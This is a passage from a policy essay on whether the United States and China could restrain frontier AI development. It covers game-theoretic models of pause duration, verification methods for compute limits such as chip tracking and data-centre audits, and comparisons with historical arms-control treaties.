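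The White House is unpersuaded, and David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would shape the rules to keep out smaller competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because start-ups may struggle to pay for assessments that Anthropic can easily afford, but a rule that favours large companies can still make their models safer.

Trump himself objects that the United States could lose its lead over China. In Shenzhen he also opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent thinks the United States can talk to China while competing with it. He calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks.

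Chinese officials speak more favorably of international rules. A foreign ministry spokesperson said in September that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In November, when a reporter asked about an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries, another spokesperson said nobody should form closed, exclusive groups, Yicai reported. Neither official said whether China would stop training runs or admit inspectors.

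Some Americans would negotiate with China only after widening the American lead. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to get far enough ahead to oversee an international safety regime. This has some logic, because a rival that cannot win has more reason to settle, as Japan did in 1922. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would not attack before the United States had superintelligence. The United States would then have to intimidate the Chinese government into accepting its terms, or overthrow it with acceptable losses. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator at home.

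A government that is pulling ahead also has less reason to stop, and it can always argue that a slightly longer lead would get it better terms in an agreement.

### The case against racing

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence. The United States might lose, the race might lead to war, or humans might lose control of the resulting AI.

The danger of war comes partly from fear of what superintelligence could do. If Chinese leaders believed that American AI was about to locate their missile submarines or make a perfect missile defence possible, they might be quicker to fire in a crisis. They might even attack American data centres first. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba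 rather than accept a shift in power.

The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. If he is right, the United States and China have less reason to start a preventive war. They also have less reason to race, because the country that came second could still deter the winner.

A race also makes losing control of AI more likely, because it leaves less time for alignment research, encourages secrecy and rewards whoever drops precautions. Rendall and colleagues cite a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. Leaders would then be in the same prisoner's dilemma, racing even though they knew the danger.

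Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing. They see neither the secrecy of the nuclear arms race nor public statements from Chinese leaders suggesting that they aim to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies.

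This is the weakest part of their case. A secret Chinese programme would leave the public record looking much the same. And by September 2026 the heads of several of the biggest American AI companies were asking to slow down, which would be odd if the industry had invented the race for its own benefit. But the evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence is also thin. Outsiders can see companies competing to sell and publish models, which is the commercial race that Beall distinguished from the race to superintelligence.

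One of their proposals, which needs neither trust nor inspectors, is for the United States to share what it learns about alignment with China, because no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes an AI model follow instructions better can also make it more useful to an army, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful.

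### How long a leader can pause alone

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan tries to work out how long restraint could last between a leading country and one six months behind. Gan takes several inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chooses the others for illustration. None is an estimate of what the United States or China can do.

In Gan's model, the follower progresses by doing its own research and by learning from the leader, for instance by copying published methods. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it slows down as it gets closer. Gan assumes that catching up would take 12 months, twice the original lag.

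In a simplified version where the follower's own research runs at a steady speed, the time to catch up is

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*.

Here *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes by copying each month, and *u* is how many times faster it gains by copying than by its own research at the moment of the halt. With *δ* = 0.133 and *u* = 3.92, *T* is 12 months. If the original gap is 100 points, the follower starts by closing about 17 points a month, 13 of them by copying. After six months the gap is 31 points, and closing it takes another six months.

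A leader in this position could stop for up to a year without being overtaken, though it would end the year with no lead. Stopping could make catastrophe much less likely. In an extremely pessimistic scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race until one has AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. That chance falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and works on safety, and only slightly further, to 27%, if both pause.

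Those figures depend heavily on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere once the first country reaches the finish. If the follower also continues to the finish, the chance of catastrophe is 94% when only the leader pauses, compared with 99% in a race.

Gan also simulates rules that slow the leader while the follower keeps racing. One rule makes researchers work with an older model, much like Amodei's waiting period. It lowers the chance of a catastrophe from the leader's own AI from 75% to 68%, but raises the chance of a catastrophe from either country's AI from 80% to 87%. The delay comes late, when models are most capable and most dangerous, and it gives the follower time to catch up. If the leader instead spent 5% of its compute on making stronger models and 25% on safety throughout, the combined risk would fall to 41%. These results also depend on the assumption that the danger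 ends once the first country finishes. Without that assumption, the waiting rule slightly lowers the combined risk, from 99% to 97%.

### How long both could pause together

Gan models a pause by both countries as a prisoner's dilemma with inspectors. Each country scores 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances and is not caught in time scores 3.2, while a country that pauses as its rival advances scores 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both score 1.0.

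If *p* is the chance of getting caught in time, a country does at least as well by keeping the deal when

2.5 ≥ 1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*),

so *p* must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. "In time" means before the follower overtakes the leader's frozen model. If inspectors would find a secret programme at an average rate of *m* per month, and they have *w* months, the chance that they find it is 1 − e^(−*mw*). This reaches 32% when *mw* is 0.383. With 12 months available, *m* can be as low as 0.032, which means that inspectors would need 31 months on average to find a secret programme.

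Monitoring lowers each country's score by 27*m*. Each country scores 1.5 higher if both pause than if both race, so neither will accept monitoring that lowers its score by more than 1.5. The table shows how much the monitoring needed to deter cheating would lower each country's score at different points in the pause.

| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring cost | If monitoring is half the price | If it is double the price |
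|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 0.43 | 1.72 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 0.50 | 2.02 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 0.60 | 2.40 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 0.73 | 2.91 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.90 | 3.60 |

At the standard price, the cost reaches 1.5 at 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower needs only 6.9 months to catch up. After that, both countries would rather race than bear that cost. At double the price, the cost is above 1.5 from the first day, so no pause can begin.

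At half the price, the pause holds for as long as the game applies, which is until month 31.8. Gan assumes a planned pause of 36 months, so a side that began cheating after month 31.8 would not have time to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

### Why growing compute shortens the time to respond

During the pause, neither country trains a stronger model, but both keep building data centres to serve customers. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so the follower has 16 times as much after two years. Quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research, so a secret programme that began in month 24 would do its own research four times as fast as one that began on the first day. The follower would be as far behind as it was before the pause, but it could close the gap in less than half the time.

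An inspection system that was fast enough at the start may therefore become too slow. If inspectors took ten months to discover a programme that began in month 12, the follower would already have overtaken the leader. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the pause could last only until month 10.9. In this model, the time to respond would stop shrinking if both countries also stopped adding chips, but customers would then get no new computing power.

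If the leader needs one month to restart after inspectors report a violation, the last safe date moves about four months earlier, from month 18.9 to month 14.8. If it needs two months, the date moves to month 10.9. A president who had to consult allies, convince Congress and bring research teams back together might well need two months.

The countries could also extend the pause to month 25.5 if the follower agreed to match the leader's safety research and inspectors could verify this, since the pause would then be safer and so worth more to both. Even that pause would be much shorter than the one in the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, in which the United States and China would hold AI at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040.

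### How much the dates depend on assumptions

Gan says that the model's values for survival and for control of the technology are not based on evidence, and the price of monitoring is also invented. Halving or doubling that price moves the result between no pause and nearly the full three years.

The game puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if both countries pause and 40% if both race, but the scenario it is based on uses about 2% and 80%. With the scenario's figures, a race is so deadly that the leader would at first tolerate cheating rather than restart it. The follower would not believe a threat to restart the race, so no amount of monitoring could deter it from cheating. Safety research eventually makes a race less deadly and the threat believable, but even then the pause holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

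If a full-speed dash by the leader carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the countries gain so little by pausing that the deal lasts only until month 0.1.

Deterring cheating also takes less monitoring than stopping it. With just enough monitoring to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To lower that to 10% at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what the pause is worth to it. A government that feared losing its independence might insist on something close to that.

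It is also unclear how much a country would gain by cheating. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader still finishes first if it restarts on schedule after 36 months. The game therefore makes sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to attack. Gan also treats monitoring only as an expense and leaves out the transparency–security trade-off that caused several earlier deals to fail.

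The dates are therefore useless as forecasts. Under most of these changes, though, a pause still gives less warning of cheating with every month it lasts, as long as compute keeps growing.

### Whether China has to be level first

Unequal great powers have often reached arms control agreements, and in Gan's model near-equality makes a pause harder. A follower six months behind that had as much compute as the leader, and didn't need to copy it, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring that follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and no pause could begin at the standard price.

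If two states are exactly equal in AI capability, neither has a gap to close, so how long a pause lasts depends on how large a lead a cheating state would need to do decisive harm. The pause lasts until month 12.4 if that lead is 12 months of progress at full speed, but never starts if it is six months.

The actual gap may be smaller than the one Gan assumes. If the follower is three months behind, like the best Chinese open-weight model, and relies on copying to the same degree, the simplified formula puts its catch-up time at six months, less than the 6.9 months that a pause requires at the standard price.

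This seems to favour those who would widen the lead before negotiating, because a longer lead gives more warning. Gan finds that halving how fast the follower learns from the leader would add 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time, while halving the growth of its research capacity would add 1.3 months. Better security at American laboratories might therefore do more to lengthen the lead than tighter limits on chips.

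But a lead also changes what each side expects from a race. Gan's main example assumes that each country would get an equal share of control if both raced. If the leader instead expects 55%, the follower has less to lose by cheating, and the pause lasts until month 10.8 instead of 18.9. At 60%, it lasts until month 2.9. If the follower expects 55%, it lasts until month 25.7. So the lead that gives the United States time to react may also make China believe that a pause would lock in its defeat. If the United States widened its lead, it would probably have to offer China something in return, such as access to chips or a promised share of the benefits.

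### How inspectors could check a limit

Any such deal depends on whether inspectors have a realistic chance of finding a secret programme. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a system that might give them that chance. Countries would ban training runs above a certain amount of compute, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

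| Method | What it could reveal | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting new chips | Chips that leave a factory but never reach a declared site | New factories that inspectors do not know about |
| Counting existing chips | Undeclared stocks | Smuggled chips, secret stockpiles and closed military sites |
| Auditing data centres | Forbidden training on declared chips | Tampering with the monitors, or training spread over many small sites |
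| Intelligence | Hidden sites and secret research teams | Sites small enough to pass for ordinary industry |

New chips are the easiest to count because a few factories make nearly all of the advanced ones. Those factories depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. Inspectors would still need access to Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones, since Huawei now sells its own chips.

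Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find, because smugglers leave no reliable records. Barnett also warns that governments might stockpile chips before a ban took effect. American and Chinese military data centres would be the hardest to check. Even a government with nothing to hide there would have to convince its rival of that, which it could hardly do without allowing inspections.

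Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what they are being used for. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a copy of the model they are training. The owner would give inspectors records of the training run, and the inspectors would repeat short stretches of it to check that the results matched the saved copies. A company that had secretly trained a different model could not easily produce matching records. But the inspectors would be handling one of the company's most valuable secrets, so both countries would need to trust the place where the inspectors worked.

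If nobody trusted the monitors, the two countries could switch off their chips and let inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. Barnett calls this a last resort, because it would also stop all the harmless work the chips were doing.

Intelligence agencies could look for what inspectors missed. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100 chips would need about 140 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts each, and satellite images would probably show its power lines and cooling equipment. A cluster of 10,000 would be harder to identify because it would need only 14 megawatts, which is not unusual for a factory. Agencies could also watch AI researchers. Barnett notes that relatively few of them can advance the frontier, so others might notice if a government recruited many of those few for a secret programme. Watching researchers would help much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

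Better algorithms could undermine all of these methods. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today, the same training would take about 370 chips after three years at the slowest of those rates, and less than one chip at the fastest. At a tenfold fall each year it would take ten chips, and inspectors could not find every group of ten chips in China or the United States.

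For this reason Barnett thinks restraint lasting more than a few months would need limits on research as well as on chips. To enforce the research limits, inspectors might regularly interview researchers about their work. This would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and a government could evade it by moving a few dozen people to a military laboratory.

A ban also has to take effect before a dangerous model is trained. A country that had trained one could delete it in front of inspectors, but it could not prove that it had kept no copy. Inspectors would then have to monitor every group of chips large enough to run the model, and a few chips in one room might be enough.

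Barnett concludes that governments should start tracking chips and preparing to monitor them now, even if they do not want a pause yet. This would be a small burden compared with a pause, and neither country would have to trust the other or slow down. Bessent expects the dialogue to cover how to test models before their release. An exchange of chip counts would be a small addition to its agenda, but it would give both governments some practice in checking each other's claims.

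## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below compares the main cases using the same questions. The name in brackets is the side that held back. In the deals with North Korea and Iran, the United States held back pressure and sanctions, not weapons. The ratings are judgements, and some could reasonably be one step higher or lower.

| Case | Parties | Military value | Ease of checking | Was the rival bound? | Did the restraint last? | Worse off? |
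|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922–36 (United States) | 5 | High | Easy | Mostly | Until the limits lapsed | Slightly, through weak Pacific bases |
| Missile treaties, 1972–2026 (United States) | 2 | High | Fairly easy | Mostly | For years at a time, but it dropped three treaties | Little sign |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (South Korea, Japan) | About 190 | Very high | Moderate, with inspectors | Not North Korea | Yes | Little sign, under American protection |
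| North Korean freeze, 1994–2002 (United States) | 2 | Very high | Easy for reactors, hard for centrifuges | Partly | Until it found cheating | Probably not |
| Iran nuclear deal, from 2015 (United States) | 7 | Very high | Fairly easy, with inspectors | Yes, at first | No, it left in 2018 | No sign before it left |
| Gas in the Iran–Iraq War (Iran) | 2 | High against troops without masks | Easy once used | No | Yes, partly for lack of choice | Yes |
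| Chemical Weapons Convention (United States) | 193 | Low against protected troops | Hard | Not Syria or Russia | Yes | Little sign |
| Biological Weapons Convention (United States) | Nearly all states | Doubtful | Very hard | Not the Soviet Union | Yes | Little sign |
| Blinding lasers (all the great powers) | Over 100 | Low | Hard | Yes | Yes | No sign |
| Landmines (Ukraine, Finland and others) | Over 150 | Medium | Moderate | Not Russia | Six gave it up | Ukraine probably was |
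| Chip controls | A few suppliers | High | Hard | Slowed at most | The United States did not hold back | Does not apply |
| Autonomous weapons talks | 128 | High | Very hard | No limit yet | No limit yet | No limit yet |
| Frontier AI, United States and China | 2 | Perhaps decisive | Moderate for training, hard for use | No limit yet | No limit yet | No limit yet |

No single factor explains the results. Rivals mostly kept the limits on battleships and missiles, even though these were among the most valued weapons of their day. Both were fairly easy to monitor, and few countries had to agree. Rivals also kept the ban on blinding lasers, which hardly any army wanted. So a limit seems to hold only if armies can do without the weapon, or if the states involved are few and can see what the others are building. This fits Coe and Vaynman's model, in which weak monitoring matters less when cheating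 brings little gain.

The biological weapons ban shows the risk of relying on a weapon's low military value to restrain a rival, because restraint depends on how useful the rival thinks the weapon is. American officials thought biological weapons were of little use, but Soviet leaders spent two decades preparing to use them.

Cheating by a rival also doesn't reliably predict whether restraint lasted. The United States has kept its ban on biological weapons for more than 50 years despite the Soviet programme, yet it left the Iran deal while Iran was keeping to the main limits. It left the ABM Treaty largely because of countries that had never signed it. Americans have about as much reason to wonder whether their own next president would keep an agreement on AI as to doubt that China would.

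The states most clearly hurt by holding back were weaker ones facing a stronger enemy, such as Iran in the 1980s and Ukraine. No major power in the table suffered badly from restraint, but major powers mostly gave up weapons that they could spare or that their rivals also limited, and they usually had nuclear weapons in reserve. None unilaterally gave up something that might decide a war, so the table can't show what would happen if the United States did this with AI.

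### Vaynman and Volpe's 24 technologies

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared a much larger set of weapons to find out how civilian uses affect arms control. They listed 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves in the industrial era, from torpedoes to cyber weapons. They counted some technologies more than once because these had changed so much over time, which brought the total to 29 cases.

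To rate distinguishability, they considered whether the military version differs from the civilian one in how it looks, how factories make it and how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. To rate integration, they considered how many jobs the technology does and how cheap it is to produce and use. They rated each property high or low without a formula, so when the signs conflicted, they had to decide which mattered most.

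Satellites show how a rating can change. In the 1960s they had a few specialized uses, and American intelligence was confident it could tell a scientific satellite from a bomb in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspections there. By the late 1970s armies and businesses were using satellites for many purposes, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. The Soviets wanted to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a full ban was impossible to verify and that inspections could reveal too much about other American systems.

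| Combination | Cases | Examples | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2 | Long-range missiles after 1970, early satellites | Agreements on both |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many agreements, with restricted inspections or none |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6 | Nuclear technology, early long-range rockets | Agreements on three, with inspectors or a narrow scope |
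| Hard to distinguish, many uses | 5 | Drones, cyber weapons, modern biotechnology | One agreement, the biological weapons ban, without inspectors |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone" because the transparency–security trade-off is worst there. Nuclear technology avoids this problem because it is separate from the rest of a country's forces. When West German officials discussed inspections with the Americans in 1967, they worried that the Soviets would use the inspections to steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but did not mention a risk to their other defences.

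The high-or-low scale hides some important differences. Nuclear technology and AI both rate as hard to distinguish, although inspectors can measure uranium enrichment and have no similar test for AI. Vaynman and Volpe also count the biological weapons ban as support for their theory because it had serious verification problems. That description is fair, but counting the ban as support makes the theory hard to refute, because even a successful negotiation in the dead zone can count in its favour.

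### Where AI falls

AI is not one of the 24 technologies, because the list leaves out components and technologies that merely improve other weapons. Vaynman and Volpe also left out semiconductors and high-performance computers, which they would have rated as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They explain that including such technologies would have made their theory look stronger than it is, since states have had little reason to limit them.

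They nevertheless expect military AI to fall in the dead zone, where controls on it would face "insurmountable challenges". Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* raises a related difficulty with AGI, because arms control has historically relied on tests, quantities or uses that other states can see.

This forecast is convincing for drone software and cyber weapons, but less convincing for training frontier models. An article in War on the Rocks uses Vaynman and Volpe's terms to place large training clusters between the extremes. Outsiders can detect a cluster by its physical signs, but the same cluster may serve commercial, research, intelligence and military users.

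Telling these users apart matters only if the agreement treats them differently. The INF Treaty banned missiles of certain ranges whether they carried nuclear or ordinary warheads, so nobody had to look inside the warhead. A limit on the size of all training runs would work similarly, because inspectors would need to measure the run but not find out who wanted the model. However, such a limit would also hold back civilian AI, and inspectors might still see company secrets. Lamberth and Scharre suggest the same approach for small drones. A treaty could ban all armed ones, whatever software they run, because weapons on a drone are easier for outsiders to see than its algorithms.

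### Why some limits hold in war

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), the longer report behind their article, Scharre and Lamberth look beyond civilian uses. They first ask whether states want a limit, which depends on how useful a weapon is and how horrible or destabilising states think it is. They then ask whether a limit is practical, which depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armed forces can obey it, whether states can see what others are doing, and how many states have to agree.

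The case of submarines shows why it matters whether armed forces can obey a rule. Under the laws of the sea, a submarine had to surface, give warning and take the crew on board before sinking a merchant ship. Germany tried to follow this rule early in the First World War, but restraint collapsed because a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. A rule that a pilot must approve every drone strike could fail for a similar reason, since the pilot cannot approve a strike once jamming has cut the link to the drone.

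Scharre and Lamberth's table lists 44 attempts at restraint, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They rate only six as plain failures. Five of the six were rules about using a weapon in war, such as the Church's medieval ban on crossbows and the 1907 ban on bombing undefended cities. The sixth was a proposed ban on submarines that never took effect.

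Wartime rules on behaviour have some of the worst results in Scharre and Lamberth's table. That is a problem for Vaynman and Volpe's advice on AI. They suggest that states could manage how others behave with a technology instead of limiting who has it, because behaviour is easier to see. Peacetime rules are more promising. For example, Lamberth and Scharre propose rules for how unmanned ships should behave near other vessels, modelled on a 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies.

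Lamberth and Scharre also found that it makes little difference whether an agreement is legally binding. Fear of retaliation matters much more. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-toothed bayonet, without any treaty, after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill soldiers caught with one. They quote Morrow's study of wars, which concluded that "Unilateral restraint is rare". Democracies are a partial exception, because their domestic institutions make them somewhat more likely to keep obeying a treaty after an opponent has broken it. The American record on biological weapons fits this, though restraint was easier because the weapons were of doubtful value.

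Scharre and Lamberth favour regulating weapons that do not exist yet by their purpose rather than by technical details, which soon become outdated. The experts in Geneva instead defined autonomous weapons by what they can do.

### How often agreements include inspections

Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021, using a database at Uppsala University in Sweden. They sorted the agreements into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body checks what states do. At the two middle levels, states either report on themselves or can only raise concerns with one another. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, had no oversight.

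States made 17 new agreements with independent checks in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, has since expired. Wan and colleagues conclude that such checks need "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability", and that this moment has passed.

The analysis came from a two-day research sprint in April 2026, so its categories deserve some caution. It lists the SALT agreements among the achievements of the inspection era, although the two sides checked compliance by satellite. States also monitored some agreements without formal oversight. The Washington Naval Treaty had no inspectors because its members could watch each other's shipyards. In eight of Vaynman and Volpe's cases, states likewise relied on their own intelligence, partly to keep foreign inspectors out.

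The decline since the 1990s is still bad news for restraining military AI, because governments that wanted inspectors in data centres would have to revive a practice they have hardly extended for 25 years. But they probably would not have to trust each other first. The Americans and Soviets insisted on inspectors in 1987 because they distrusted each other.

### Whether treaties work at all

Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises the widest comparison, a review of treaties of every kind that they and their colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The team collected 224 statistical studies of treaties' effects and pooled the results of the 82 best. Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on security, human rights, the environment, humanitarian matters and the sea had no measurable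 effect overall, and some may have done harm. For example, countries that joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child had more child labour afterwards, perhaps because repressive governments sign such treaties for the prestige.

Outside trade and finance, the only design feature associated with better treaty results was a way to punish violators, such as fines or expulsion. Oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Negotiations among fewer countries also seemed to do better. Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that the dividing line was about five countries and that the team had analysed 53 treaties in all.

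These results are a reason to doubt that a worldwide treaty on military AI would work, but they are less relevant to a deal between Washington and Beijing, because the review included only treaties with more than two countries. That leaves out SALT, the INF Treaty and New START. Poirier and Hoffman also mention that a lack of measurable effect can mean either that a treaty failed or that too few good studies exist.

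The finding on oversight may also mislead, because governments demand inspectors where they expect cheating. Suppose that, without inspectors, 40% of states would cheat on difficult treaties and 10% on easy ones. If inspectors halve cheating and only the difficult treaties have them, 20% of states would cheat under the inspected treaties and 10% under the others. Inspectors would look useless or even harmful, although they had cut cheating on the difficult treaties from 40% to 20%.

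### Why comparisons settle so little

With so few cases, most patterns are only suggestive. In 11 of Vaynman and Volpe's cases, military uses of the technology were hard to distinguish from civilian ones. Three of the six technologies with few uses led to agreements, as did one of the five with many. If the four agreements had fallen among the 11 cases at random, the group with many uses would still have had at most one about 35% of the time. Vaynman and Volpe rely more on what officials wrote at the time. The documents on anti-satellite weapons are persuasive, but they explain only that case.

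Even a well-documented case may have several explanations. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the success of the 1972 missile talks after the failure of 1964. Vaynman and Volpe instead emphasise that Soviet missiles became easier to distinguish from spacecraft. In the early 1960s the Soviets launched both from similar pads, often with the same rockets. By 1971 the missiles were in silos, and American intelligence could easily tell the two apart. The Soviet Union had also caught up in missile numbers by then. Any of these changes might have been enough, and there is no way to test their effects separately.

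States also choose which treaties to join. In 2005 the political scientist Jana von Stein argued that treaties mostly screen countries, attracting those that would have complied anyway. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain, and that von Stein's result depended on strong statistical assumptions. Their dispute concerned a rule about currencies. Statistical studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty face the same problem of separating the two effects, with far less data.

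Lists of agreements have a similar bias. Scharre and Lamberth's table leaves out the Baruch Plan and the 1964 missile freeze because governments never agreed on them, so its count of six failures out of 44 makes arms control look much more successful than it has been. But such lists also miss most cases where states decided against a weapon without telling anyone.

Researchers disagree on what counts as success. Vaynman and Volpe treat anti-satellite weapons as a failure because three rounds of talks produced no treaty, while Scharre and Lamberth treat them as a success because the United States and the Soviet Union largely held back without one. Scharre and Lamberth also rate the Biological Weapons Convention "generally successful, with some exceptions", although one exception was the Soviet biological weapons programme, the largest in history. That rating makes sense if the aim was to persuade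 most countries to give up germ weapons, but the treaty failed if its purpose was to assure the United States in 1975 that the Soviet Union would keep its word.
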